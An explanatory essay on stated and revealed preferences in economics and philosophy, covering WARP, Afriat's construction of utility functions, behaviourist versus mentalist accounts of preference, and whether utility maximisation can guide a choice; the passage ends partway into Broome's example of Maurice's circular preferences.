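# Stated and Revealed Preferences: Is a Rational Agent Bound to Act on What Its Choices Reveal?

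## What stated and revealed preferences are

A stated preference is a ranking of options that a person reports in words, and a revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from the person's choices. The two can differ. For example, a woman might say she wants to spend her evenings writing a novel but watch television on nine evenings out of ten. She has stated a preference for writing, but on the simplest interpretation, her choices reveal a preference for television.

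Suppose someone says she wants to spend her evenings writing but has so far chosen to watch television. Some economists treat the ranking that her choices show as the real one. On that view, watching television needs no excuse, and writing tonight would look like a departure from what she wants. Her friends may take her at her word and see the television as the lapse. Whether either choice is irrational depends on what a preference is and what having one requires of a person. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from economics, where "preference" and "utility" have technical meanings that imply less than the everyday ones.

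### Preference and utility

To prefer writing to television is to rank writing above television, whether or not one much likes either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out the usual treatment, which starts from two relations: strict preference, where A ranks above B, and indifference, where A and B rank equally. Indifference differs from having no ranking. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and may also deny that the two would be equally bad. An observer can tell the two conditions apart by adding a small bonus to one option, provided the person values the bonus. Someone who is indifferent should then take the option with the bonus, whereas someone who has no ranking may still be unable to choose.

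Economists usually require a ranking to be complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. When both conditions hold and the number of options is finite, one can give each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function, and it "represents" the ranking. An infinite set of options may require further conditions. If a ranking puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, no utility function can represent it, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

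Suppose the woman says she ranks writing above television and television above housework. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and −5. Economists call this utility "ordinal" because only the order of the numbers matters. The numbers do not measure pleasure, and the gap between 1,000 and 2 does not mean she wants to write much more than she wants to watch television.

A utility maximiser is then any agent that we can describe as always choosing the available option with the highest number. The agent need not calculate anything. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) compared this to a falling apple, whose path physicists can describe as the solution to a minimisation problem without supposing that the apple deliberates.

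The woman has two rankings, each with its own utility function. The function that fits what she says assigns the highest number to writing, while the one that fits what she does most evenings assigns it to television. Both rankings can be complete and transitive, so the mathematics of representation gives no reason to call either of them hers.

### From removing utility to constructing it

Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938, wanting at first to do without utility altogether. Economists had by then largely stopped trying to measure satisfaction and instead worked with consumers' rankings, but these couldn't be observed either. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson proposed to place conditions only on observable choices, and to derive from them the limits on consumer demand that economists had previously derived from utility.

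Samuelson later stressed a different worry. Before the mid-1930s, he recalled, some economists insisted that people act to maximise their utility. When challenged to say what utility was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. Once utility is removed, that argument reduces to "people do what they do", so Samuelson wanted a condition that someone's choices could fail to meet.

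The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, is such a condition. If a consumer chooses x when a different option y is affordable, she never chooses y when x is affordable. The shopper in the following example breaks WARP by how many kilos of rice and beans she buys on two days.

| Day | Prices (rice, beans) | She buys (rice, beans) | Cost | Other day's bundle | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
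| Monday | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |

Each day she buys more of the more expensive food. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had 2 left over, enough to increase it to 5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans, which cost exactly 10. If she always prefers more of both foods and picked the best bundle she could afford, then (2, 4) is at least as good for her as (5, 2.5), which is better than (4, 2). On Tuesday she could have bought 2.5 kilos of rice and 5 of beans for 10, so by the same reasoning (4, 2) is at least as good as (2.5, 5), which is better than (2, 4). No assignment of numbers to the bundles can represent these preferences, because each bundle would need a higher number than the other.

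The argument needs the assumption that more is better. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that without this restriction or a similar one, every possible set of purchases fits a utility function that gives all bundles the same number, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them. The argument also assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same. If she stopped liking beans on Monday night, her two purchases break the axiom even though she made no mistake on either day.

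WARP also bears on whether a "revealed preference" is a preference in the economist's sense, which requires a complete and transitive ranking. An observer can always note which of two options someone takes, but these comparisons may not form such a ranking. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) describes a traveller who takes Amsterdam over Brussels, but would take either option when choosing between Brussels and Korea or between Korea and Amsterdam. If Amsterdam and Brussels each tie with Korea, transitivity requires them to tie with each other, and they do not. When an observer knows what an agent would choose from every possible set of options, WARP holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking accounts for all the choices.

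WARP compares purchases only two at a time, so it does not rule out a consumer who reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that forbids such cycles of any length, and he showed that it captures everything that maximising ordinal utility implies for demand. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) note in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Houthakker and Samuelson both assumed one can observe a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at all prices. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967. He showed when a utility function fits a finite list of purchases, which is the kind of data an economist might actually have, and how to construct that function.

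Afriat's method asks for two numbers for each purchase: a utility level u and a positive weight λ. Write p for the prices and x for the bundle bought, with t and s marking any two purchases on the list. The numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of x(s) at prices p(t) − cost of x(t) at prices p(t)].

A more orderly shopper buys (4, 3) at Monday's prices and (3, 4) at Tuesday's. Each bundle costs her 10 on the day, and the other day's bundle would have cost 11, so she never passed over something that she bought later. The bracket equals 1 in both directions. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both weights to 1 satisfies the inequalities, because 0 is less than 1. Afriat's utility function for r kilos of rice and b of beans is then the smaller of r + 2b − 10 and 2r + b − 10. Any bundle that she could afford on Monday has r + 2b no greater than 10, so its utility is at most 0. The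 bundle that she bought has a utility of exactly 0, so it maximises the function within her budget. The same holds for Tuesday.

Run the method on the first shopper and it breaks down. The bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both ways, so each utility level would have to lie below the other. Dziewulski and colleagues state the general result: a utility function that rises with every good fits the purchases if and only if they contain no circle of revealed preferences with at least one strict link, where a link is strict if the bundle passed over was cheaper than the one bought. (Real households often fail tests of this kind.)

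Beck observes that a programme meant to remove utility from economics ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Historians disagree about whether Samuelson changed his mind. In 1938 he wrote that he saw little importance in the one implication of utility theory that WARP did not yield. After Houthakker supplied it in 1950, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with the full implications. In his Nobel lecture he added that he had guessed at the stronger axiom early on, could not prove that it worked, and was persuaded to leave it out. That recollection, made three decades later, is weaker evidence than his printed remark from 1938, although the two are not strictly incompatible. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, examines the question using Samuelson's archives and argues that revealed preference is a broad framework containing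 several distinct theories.

The dispute also affects how to interpret choices. If the aim was to eliminate preferences, there are none for choices to reveal, but if it was to test whether people maximise utility, choices are evidence, and other things might be too.

### Three claims under one name

Beck separates three things that people mean by "revealed preference theory".

As a research programme, revealed preference is the body of methods just described. Economists today use them mostly for projection. They fit a utility function to the choices they have observed and use it to infer choices in situations they have not. An economist could use a record of the woman's evenings to forecast her next one and still believe everything she says about her novel.

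As a claim about evidence, the theory holds that economics should consider only what people choose. This would exclude her announcement about the novel and a psychologist's findings about her. This claim goes well beyond the programme. It also fits poorly with economic models that seem to describe people's beliefs and desires, since what people say is ordinary evidence of both.

Behaviourism about preference, which some philosophers have recently defended, holds that a preference, at least in economics, is nothing but a pattern of actual or possible choices. Its rival, mentalism, holds that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices. The behaviourist claim concerns only the economist's technical term. In Beck's example, an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her own mind.

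The behaviourist claim that preferences are patterns of choice would, if true, support the claim about evidence, because data on choices would be the natural place to look for preferences. But consistent choices do not establish the behaviourist claim. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a man who knows clearly what he desires but, through some fault or a badly chosen rule of thumb, always takes the option he desires least. His choices pass every test of consistency, and the utility function that fits them perfectly reverses his own ranking. A behaviourist can reply that the function is meant to describe what he chooses, not what he desires. But this reply gives up any claim that the function shows what he really wants, and it was that kind of claim that made the woman's evenings seem to outrank her words.

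### How researchers elicit stated preferences

The simplest way to learn people's stated preferences is to ask them to rank or rate options. To estimate a value in money, economists often use contingent valuation, in which they describe a change, such as a cleaner river, and ask respondents whether they would pay a given sum for it. In a choice experiment, they describe several packages that differ in price and other features, and respondents say which they would take. These answers resemble choices, but respondents neither pay the price nor receive the package.

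Researchers ask people what they prefer because some preferences never show up in their choices. Nobody chooses which lottery prize to win, yet people have preferences among prizes. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players do best if both play a, less well if both play b, and worst if they fail to match. Each player prefers both playing a to both playing b, but no choice within the game reveals that preference, because neither player controls what the other does.

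The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret people's answers about what they prefer, and each makes the answers evidence of something different. The first treats answers as more behaviour, which can be influenced by other preferences, such as a wish for privacy or status. If the woman talks about her novel at parties, she may be choosing how to appear. The second treats answers as reports by someone with privileged access to her own mind. This gives them more authority but makes it hard to explain how they could be false. On either reading, a stated preference may differ from what she wants.

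### Three senses of "bound"

Even if all three claims about revealed preference were true, the woman still would not know whether she could rationally write tonight. The step from "your choices reveal a preference for television" to "you would be irrational to write" requires a further premise about how preferences bind an agent, and "bound" has at least three meanings.

"Bound" can mean that she is unable to do otherwise, as a falling apple is bound to hit the ground. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, something like this may be true of her, because an evening spent writing would become part of the pattern and so could not go against it. A forecaster who says she is bound to watch because she nearly always does is making a weaker claim of the same kind. He may be right nine times in ten, but that doesn't show whether writing would be a mistake.

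It can mean that rationality requires her to be consistent. WARP, read as a rule for choosers, is a strict requirement of this kind. If she has the same two options every night, writing and watching television, a single evening of writing violates it, no matter how many evenings she spends watching television. An economist might answer that she is indifferent between the two, or that writing when rested and writing when tired are different options. Even where the axiom does apply, it rules out a combination of choices without identifying which of them should have been different.

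Or it can mean that she has a reason to comply, something that counts in favour of watching. The fact that she finds television restful may be one. It is much less clear that having watched on most other nights is a reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that we rarely count "because I preferred to do this" as giving a reason for a choice. The same doubt applies to her words. If saying that she wants to write gives her a reason to write, someone has to explain whether that reason comes from saying it, from wanting it, or from whatever it is about a novel that makes her want to write one.

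## The view that a preference is a pattern of choice

If we ask whether the woman has a reason to follow her preference for television, we assume that she has this preference and could fail to act on it. Behaviourists about preference deny that she could fail. On their view, an economist who says that she prefers television to writing means only that she chooses television when both are available, or would choose it. Her preference is this pattern of choice, not a separate mental state that she could follow or defy. Most philosophers of economics have rejected this view, but many economists hold it.

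### What the view offers economists

Economists can usually observe what people buy but seldom what they are thinking when they buy it. If a preference is a state of mind, an economist has to infer it from the purchases, and the inference may be wrong. No inference is needed if the preference simply is the pattern of purchases. Beck replies that avoiding the inference matters little unless preferences defined this way can still serve their purposes, including predicting and explaining what people choose. The advantage therefore depends on how well the view answers the objections to it.

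A second attraction is independence from psychology, which Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended against neuroeconomics, the study of economic decisions through brain activity. The economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes a passage in which they accept that psychology can inspire economic models and that experiments can challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. They object to researchers appealing "directly to the neuroscience evidence" to reject a model. Bryan Caplan, a critic writing for Econlib (2006), thought the best parts of their essay rested on the sensible observation that findings about one subject cannot contradict claims about another. If "she prefers television" describes only what the woman chooses, a brain scan showing more pleasure when she writes would not contradict it.

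This protects economists only when their claims are about choices. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics also has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. One example of such content seems to be the players' preference for one joint outcome of a game over another when neither player can choose between the two.

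The third attraction is generality. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose in many ways, including from habit, impulse, a sense of obligation or long calculation. Psychologists disagree about the mechanisms but agree that they vary. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. An economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice can use one formal apparatus for all these agents, provided that they respond consistently to what they believe or register about their surroundings. Thoma calls this "black-boxing" the mental causes of choice, which does not require denying that those causes exist.

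### What could count as a departure

If choice reveals preference in this sense, "there is no gap between what an agent chooses and what he prefers", as *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, puts it. Suppose the woman watches television for nine evenings and writes on the tenth. The tenth evening is part of the pattern, so it cannot go against her preference. She also cannot consult her revealed preference to find out what to do tonight, because tonight's choice helps determine what that preference is.

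Unless she is indifferent or the tenth evening offered different options, two descriptions remain. One is that her choices are inconsistent with each other. In that case no single ranking fits all ten evenings, and there is no ranking for the tenth to violate. The other is that her taste changed after the ninth evening, so that one ranking fits the first nine and another fits the tenth. She has then made no mistake at all. A more relaxed behaviourist might define her preference as whatever she chooses most often, which would make the tenth evening an exception. But it would be an exception in the way that a dry day is an exception in a wet month, and nobody thinks the dry day has gone wrong. (Critics charge that a norm on these terms has no content, which is a separate dispute.)

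Economists of the Austrian school hold a similar-sounding doctrine called "demonstrated preference". Murray Rothbard set it out in 1956, and the Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference* quotes him at length. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, Rothbard deduces that the man ranked the concert higher on his scale of values.

The doctrine differs from behaviourism in what it takes a preference to be. Rothbard starts from the idea that people, unlike stones and planets, act for a purpose, so their choices demonstrate how they rank the alternatives they have in mind. The Mises Institute's article explicitly denies that this is a claim about the meaning of "preference". An Austrian can accept that people have other preferences and leave the study of them to psychologists.

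It also differs in how it treats time. Rothbard saw no reason to assume that a ranking stays the same from one moment to the next. He distinguished consistency, which requires a transitive ranking at a given time, from constancy, which requires the same ranking over time, and he thought that only a failure of consistency might be called irrational. On his account, the woman's choice on each of the ten evenings demonstrates her ranking that evening, and none of the ten choices departs from her preferences. The Austrian claim therefore covers every purposive choice without depending on stable tastes. But her past evenings give no ground for predicting the next one, unless someone adds the assumption of constancy that Rothbard rejected. No set of purchases made on different days could count against the doctrine either, because the shopper who broke WARP would have wanted different things on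 Monday and Tuesday.

Austrians also deny that indifference can be the basis of a choice. The Mises Institute's *Choice and Preference* gives the example of a buyer who wants 200 boxes of oranges from a seller with about 2,500. Asked which 200 he wants, the buyer points to the ones on the left. He has not revealed a preference for those boxes over the others, because he just wants 200 boxes without further trouble and the differences between boxes play no part in his choice. In the same way, if the woman turns on the television because the remote control is nearer than her laptop, she may have demonstrated a preference for less effort and no preference about novels. To know which preference she demonstrated, an economist has to know which differences she was considering, and the act alone does not show that.

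### The argument from belief

Beck takes an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who goes by the act alone will conclude that Sam prefers eating wasabi to leaving it, and will probably be wrong about what she does next time. Sam would have left the wasabi if she had known what it was, even though her tastes would have been the same. So the same preferences can lead to different choices when beliefs differ. We therefore cannot know what Sam preferred just from knowing what she chose, as we could if preferences were nothing but choices.

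The argument has less force in the theory of consumer demand, where revealed preference began, because models there usually assume that consumers know what they are buying. It matters more in models of choice under uncertainty, which often contain one function for the agent's utilities and another for her degrees of belief. An economist needs both to predict what the agent will do.

A behaviourist might answer that a preference is a pattern of choice in given circumstances, and that Sam's beliefs are among the circumstances. The philosopher Francesco Guala dismissed this answer because he thought it brought back the psychological concepts that behaviourists had set out to eliminate.

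Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that beliefs have to come in, but only in the description of the options. Beck quotes two conditions on that description. It must fit what the agent believes about her possible actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature she perceives if her choice would depend on whether she believed it was present. Under the first condition, Sam's option is described as eating avocado. Under the second, the economist leaves out the pattern on the spoon's handle, unless Sam would have chosen differently with another spoon. With the options described this way, a preference is still just a pattern of choices among them, and the economist has said nothing about what Sam desires.

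In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz doubts that the first condition works. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you mix them up and take the petrol. The description "taking water or taking petrol" seems consistent with your beliefs about what is on offer, yet it would be absurd to conclude that you prefer petrol. Thoma can answer this by applying the condition to each act separately. You believe that picking up this particular cup will get you water, so "taking water" is the description of what you did.

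Schwarz's second example is harder. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana may only suspect that the apple is made of wax. Suppose she gives a real apple a value of 10, a banana 6 and a wax apple 0, where the sizes of the numbers now matter as well as their order. If she is 90 per cent sure that the apple is real, its expected value is 9 and she takes it. If she is 50 per cent sure, its expected value is 5 and she takes the banana. Her ranking of the three things is the same in both cases, and a rule that considers only whether she believes something, not how strongly, cannot distinguish them.

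The usual remedy comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who treated each act as a gamble that yields different outcomes in different states of the world. Given enough choices between gambles, an economist can construct degrees of belief and utilities together. Degrees of belief can then be mere representations of an agent's preferences, as they are on the behaviouristic reading that *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) contrasts with the mentalistic one. But, as Schwarz notes, somebody first has to decide which gamble each act amounts to. "Taking the apple" is a poor description of the act because it rules out the possibility that the apple is wax. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" is better because it matches how the chooser sees the situation. So even when choices supply the probabilities, the economist must still partly rely on the chooser's point of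 view.

Beck objects to Thoma's second condition. He asks why an economist should include exactly those features that would change the agent's choice. The obvious explanation is that the agent cares about them. If so, Thoma's economist needs the same information as one who describes options by what the agent's preferences respond to, and only the name for it differs.

That objection seems to prove less than Beck wants. A behaviourist can say that she includes those features because her predictions fail without them, and she can find them by varying what people believe and watching what they choose. She need not say why a feature makes a difference. Even if she and the mentalist need the same information, that alone does not show that the mentalist's description is right. Thoma can therefore still claim that preferences are patterns of choice, though with graded beliefs in place of her simple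 condition. Her reply does not support the claim that economists should consider only choices as evidence. As Beck observes, one cannot work out beliefs from behaviour without already knowing something about preferences, and asking Sam what she thought was on the spoon is an easy way to avoid this circularity.

### The argument from causation

Economists often use preferences to explain people's choices. For example, a diner orders the vegetarian dish because she prefers vegetarian food. If that preference is nothing but her choosing, the explanation becomes "she chose it because she chose it". Nothing can cause itself, so a preference of this kind cannot have caused her order.

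Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, separates two complaints about explaining choices by revealed preferences. One is that the explanation is circular. The other is that it is not causal, and a science should give causal explanations where it can. Some behaviourists readily accept the second complaint. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that it is a fallacy to say that someone chooses an option because its utility is higher, since economists assign it the higher utility because she chooses it.

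Vredenburgh answers both complaints with a different account of explanation, the unificationist one, on which one explains facts by showing that many of them follow from a few. For example, five dishes can make up 26 different menus of two or more. If a diner's choices are consistent and she is never indifferent, a single ranking of the five dishes determines what she picks from each menu. The ranking shows an observer how her choices are related, which a list of 26 separate orders would not. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little making a similar point in 1949. Little held that a map of England does explain the terrain, although the mapmaker worked only from the terrain.

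This answers the charge of circularity, because a pattern of choices is different from any one choice within it. But it gives only what Thoma herself calls a "thin" explanation. If the woman is told that she watched television tonight because she prefers it, she learns that tonight resembles her other evenings. She does not learn what made her turn it on, and she gains no reason to turn it on tomorrow.

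Beck concentrates on two more ambitious replies, both meant to show that behaviourists can still give causal explanations. The first uses the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible manipulation of X alone would change Y. One choice can cause another in this sense. In Beck's example, a cook decides to light the stove because he has decided to turn on the gas, and he would not have used the lighter otherwise. The question is whether the connections economists draw between preferences are also causal in this sense.

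Standard theory requires someone who chooses coffee over tea also to prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails to one that gives her tea on heads and nothing on tails. A behaviourist who wants a causal reading has to claim that the first choice brings about the second. To test this, one would have to change the first choice and leave everything else about her alone, perhaps by jogging her hand so that it lands on the tea. What goes on in her head would be unchanged, so she would still pick the toss for coffee. The two choices go together because something else produces both. An experimenter could change both by changing her tastes, but that would be an intervention on their cause. Beck adds that a behaviourist who counts it as an intervention on the choice itself will struggle to say how her view differs from mentalism.

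The second reply treats a preference as a link between context and choice. "She prefers x" would mean that she chooses x in contexts of a certain kind, and changing the context would change the choice. Beck accepts that contexts cause choices but doubts that this captures what economists say about preferences. He uses an example of Guala's in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry the fair will not happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. The behaviourist can say the difference is that Tony would give if others did and Vince would not. But we could have guessed this beforehand from Tony's regret. If his regret shows us what moves him, it is good evidence about what he would do, and it is hard to see why it would be evidence otherwise.

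Beck's arguments against both causal replies are persuasive, but they do not affect Vredenburgh's main answer, unification, which does not depend on preferences being causes. A behaviourist can therefore keep a thin kind of explanation, but cannot say that a preference made anyone do anything.

### Functionalism as the rival

Many mentalists want to keep that causal claim without tying economics to a theory of the brain, and functionalism offers a way to do so. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it leads to. If a state combines with the belief that there is coffee in the cup to make someone reach for it, that state can count as a preference for coffee, whether it consists of careful judgement or of habit. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which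 physicists also cannot observe directly but take to be real.

Beck argues that functionalism keeps most of what attracted economists to behaviourism. It applies to agents with very different psychologies, and economists who adopt it need not choose between psychological theories. It also leaves economics a separate discipline, although psychologists and neuroscientists may supply it with evidence.

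Thoma argues against functionalism on the grounds that the preferences in decision theory do not play the part that desires play in everyday explanation. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. He explains this by saying that she likes the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. He also knows that she was not indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink and she had had to look for it. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, he has to rank detailed options such as "coffee with no meeting ahead" and "tea before an important meeting". But simpler desires explain her behaviour, namely a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Thoma also sees little reason to think that people usually form such detailed attitudes before they choose.

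Beck replies that functionalists can take the role of a preference from economic theory rather than everyday talk. They can then count the whole process that yields coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings as the preference. According to Beck, Thoma anticipates this and answers that the whole process explains nothing that the pattern of choice does not. Beck disagrees, and imagines an economist who has seen the agent only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice observed so far, but it is false as a description of what produces the agent's choices, because that process is sensitive to meetings. A functionalist who assigns this function therefore does more than summarise the data, because assigning it rules out some mechanisms.

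The example counts against a behaviourist who considers only actual choices. One who includes hypothetical choices can also reject the function, because the woman in the example would choose tea before a meeting. But then something must make that true of her on a quiet morning. The natural candidate is some fact about how she is disposed to choose, which is very nearly the state functionalists call a preference.

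In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma answers the philosopher Daniel Hausman by recommending that economists first describe options in whatever detail best captures people's choices, and only then ask which mental states explain the pattern. She warns that the two tasks may call for different levels of detail. This is sensible advice for anyone building a model, and a functionalist can accept it too. It supports using choices to construct preferences, but gives little support to the claim that a preference is nothing more than the choices.

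Giving up behaviourism may change less for the woman than expected, however. If her preference is the whole process that produces her choices, as on Beck's broad version, she still cannot knowingly choose against it, since whatever made her write would be part of that process. Beck notes that choice against preference is also impossible on Hausman's view, in which preferences are rankings that include every consideration the agent finds relevant. The woman can act against a preference only if it includes less than everything that moves her. It might be a ranking that usually guides her but that tiredness or habit can override. In that case, if she reaches for the remote control out of habit, she may be acting against her preference, even if she has done the same on nine evenings out of ten.

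## Whether a requirement that no choice can break is a requirement

Economists often say that a rational agent maximises utility. If they mean this as advice, it ought sometimes to favour one of the woman's options tonight over the other. But if her utility function only summarises her choices, the advice favours television when she watches television and writing when she writes. This suspicion can be turned into an argument that the requirement is trivial:

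1. A person prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x over y, or would do so, and her utility function is an assignment of numbers that represents these preferences.
2. Rationality requires her to choose an available option with the highest utility.
3. Given the definition in premise 1, no available option ever has a higher utility than the one she chooses.
4. So she meets the requirement whatever she does.
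5. A requirement that she meets whatever she does cannot guide her.
6. So the requirement to maximise utility guides nothing.

In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) compares a requirement that no choice can break to the commands of the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king wants obedience above all. When the little prince yawns, the king forbids it. The prince says he can't help it, so the king orders him to yawn. When the prince is then too frightened to yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When asked to command a sunset, the king looks up the time of sunset in an almanac and promises to give the order then, at about twenty to eight that evening.

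Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no authority over anyone, because he fits his commands to what he expects to happen anyway. People fit their actions to a genuine norm. An economist who constructs a utility function from the woman's choices fits the function to the choices, so telling her to maximise it has no more authority over her than the king's command has over the sunset.

Economists who use utility functions only to describe and predict choices can accept this conclusion, because they never offered premise 2 as advice. The argument is a problem for anyone who tells the woman that, because her evenings reveal a preference for television, she would be irrational to write. This critic must hold both that her choices determine what she prefers and that she can choose against that preference.

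### Whether inconsistency is a way to fail

*Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) allows one exception to the claim that nobody can fail to maximise utility: on these definitions, you "can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". If someone's choices go round in a circle, no utility function represents them all, and step 3 does not apply to that person. The requirement to maximise utility then amounts to a consistency condition such as WARP, which some choices violate.

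Sen thought consistency was a very weak requirement. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person one preference ranking and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he does. Someone who doesn't distinguish between these may show no inconsistency in his choices, but Sen calls him "a bit of a fool".

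Hubin argues that, on these definitions, nobody can break the requirement, even through inconsistency. The usual example of inconsistent preferences is a trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with C and will pay $1 for any swap that gets her something she prefers. She pays to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and ends up with C again and $3 less.

Hubin compares her with Arnold, who visits a spa where it costs $1 to enter any room. Arnold is tired after work and sits in the Jacuzzi. He moves to the sauna and then to the swimming pool for a quick workout, which tires him, so he pays to enter the Jacuzzi again. The table begins with Arnold in the Jacuzzi and leaves out the dollar he first paid to get in.

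| | The trader has | Arnold is in | Each has since paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | the Jacuzzi | $0 |
| After one payment | B | the sauna | $1 |
| After two payments | A | the pool | $2 |
| After three payments | C | the Jacuzzi | $3 |

Arnold and the trader make matching payments, yet only the trader looks irrational. We can understand why someone would want a soak, a sauna, a swim and another soak. We assume that the trader has no similar wish to own B for a while and then A, but we cannot infer this from her payments. An economist who defines preferences by choices therefore has no grounds for the assumption. He has to allow that she may have wanted each object for a short time, in which case her swaps make as much sense as Arnold's moves. Hubin concludes that, on these definitions, she cannot fail to maximise her utility.

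The economist could also say that the trader's tastes changed between swaps, as the shopper's may have changed between Monday and Tuesday. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that the theory restricts only what an agent is disposed to choose at a given time.

Hubin's conclusion seems too quick if behaviourists also consider hypothetical choices, as most do. Suppose that before the first swap we let the trader either keep C and her $3 or go through the whole series. If she would keep C and the money, she did not want the swaps for their own sake. Arnold, offered the chance to stay in the Jacuzzi and keep his $3, would presumably still pay to move around. A behaviourist can therefore tell the two apart by what they would choose.

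*Rational choice*, a paper that defines preference by dispositions to choose, bases a requirement on a comparison of this kind. If someone's choices let her reach an outcome through a sequence of decisions, that outcome must be one she would have chosen directly from everything the sequence could lead to. The trader ends up with C and $3 less. She violates the requirement if she would not choose this directly when she could have C and keep the money. So even when choices define preferences, there can be a requirement that some people break.

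But we can apply this requirement only after deciding what the outcomes are. Arnold also ends up where he started, but with $3 less, and he meets the requirement only if we count being in the Jacuzzi after a sauna and a swim as different from simply being in the Jacuzzi. The trader's defender can likewise say that she reached "C by way of three swaps", which nobody could have offered her directly, so there is nothing to compare it with. To reject this defence, we need a reason to think his description is too fine-grained.

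### Tea before a meeting

Describing options more finely can also make much simpler choices consistent. The drinker in Thoma's example has coffee on a quiet morning and tea before an important meeting. If her options on both days are described as coffee and tea, she has reversed her choice and broken WARP. If the descriptions include the occasion, she chose between "coffee on a quiet morning" and "tea on a quiet morning" on one day, and between "coffee before a meeting" and "tea before a meeting" on the other. WARP does not restrict how her choice from one pair relates to her choice from the other, so she has not broken it.

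That seems the right way to describe her options, since she cares about the meeting. But if she changes drinks when there is no meeting, an economist who wants her choices to be consistent can treat tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday as different options.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a recipe that also works for preferences that go in a circle. Suppose someone takes coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. The recipe is to treat coffee as two outcomes, depending on the alternative, and one can then assign these numbers:

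- coffee when the alternative is tea: 4
- tea: 3
- juice: 2
- coffee when the alternative is juice: 1

She now takes the option with the higher number in each of her three choices. The method doesn't depend on any facts about drinks, so it works for any circle of three options, including the trader's.

An economist who describes options this finely can no longer use past choices to predict future ones. Hubin points out that behaviour alone never shows which features of a situation matter. Without an assumption about which ones do, no future choice is inconsistent with past choices, or even made less likely by them. On the finest description, the fact that someone has always chosen tea on Mondays reveals nothing about what they will choose on a Tuesday.

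We cannot forbid all fine-grained descriptions of options, because some are clearly reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example of Sen's in which a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered both apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle, but it disappears once we describe taking the big apple as leaving your friend with the small one.

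Filipović's own example is Herb, whose only objective is a higher return on his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. The recipe works for Herb as it does for the polite guest. If everyone may use it, the requirement to have a transitive ranking rules out nothing. This is a serious problem for those who think practical rationality is only a matter of consistent preferences, because they have no other requirement to fall back on.

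### Broome's remedy

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in the early 1990s and used the example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home is cowardly. His preferences are circular, though his explanation makes some sense.

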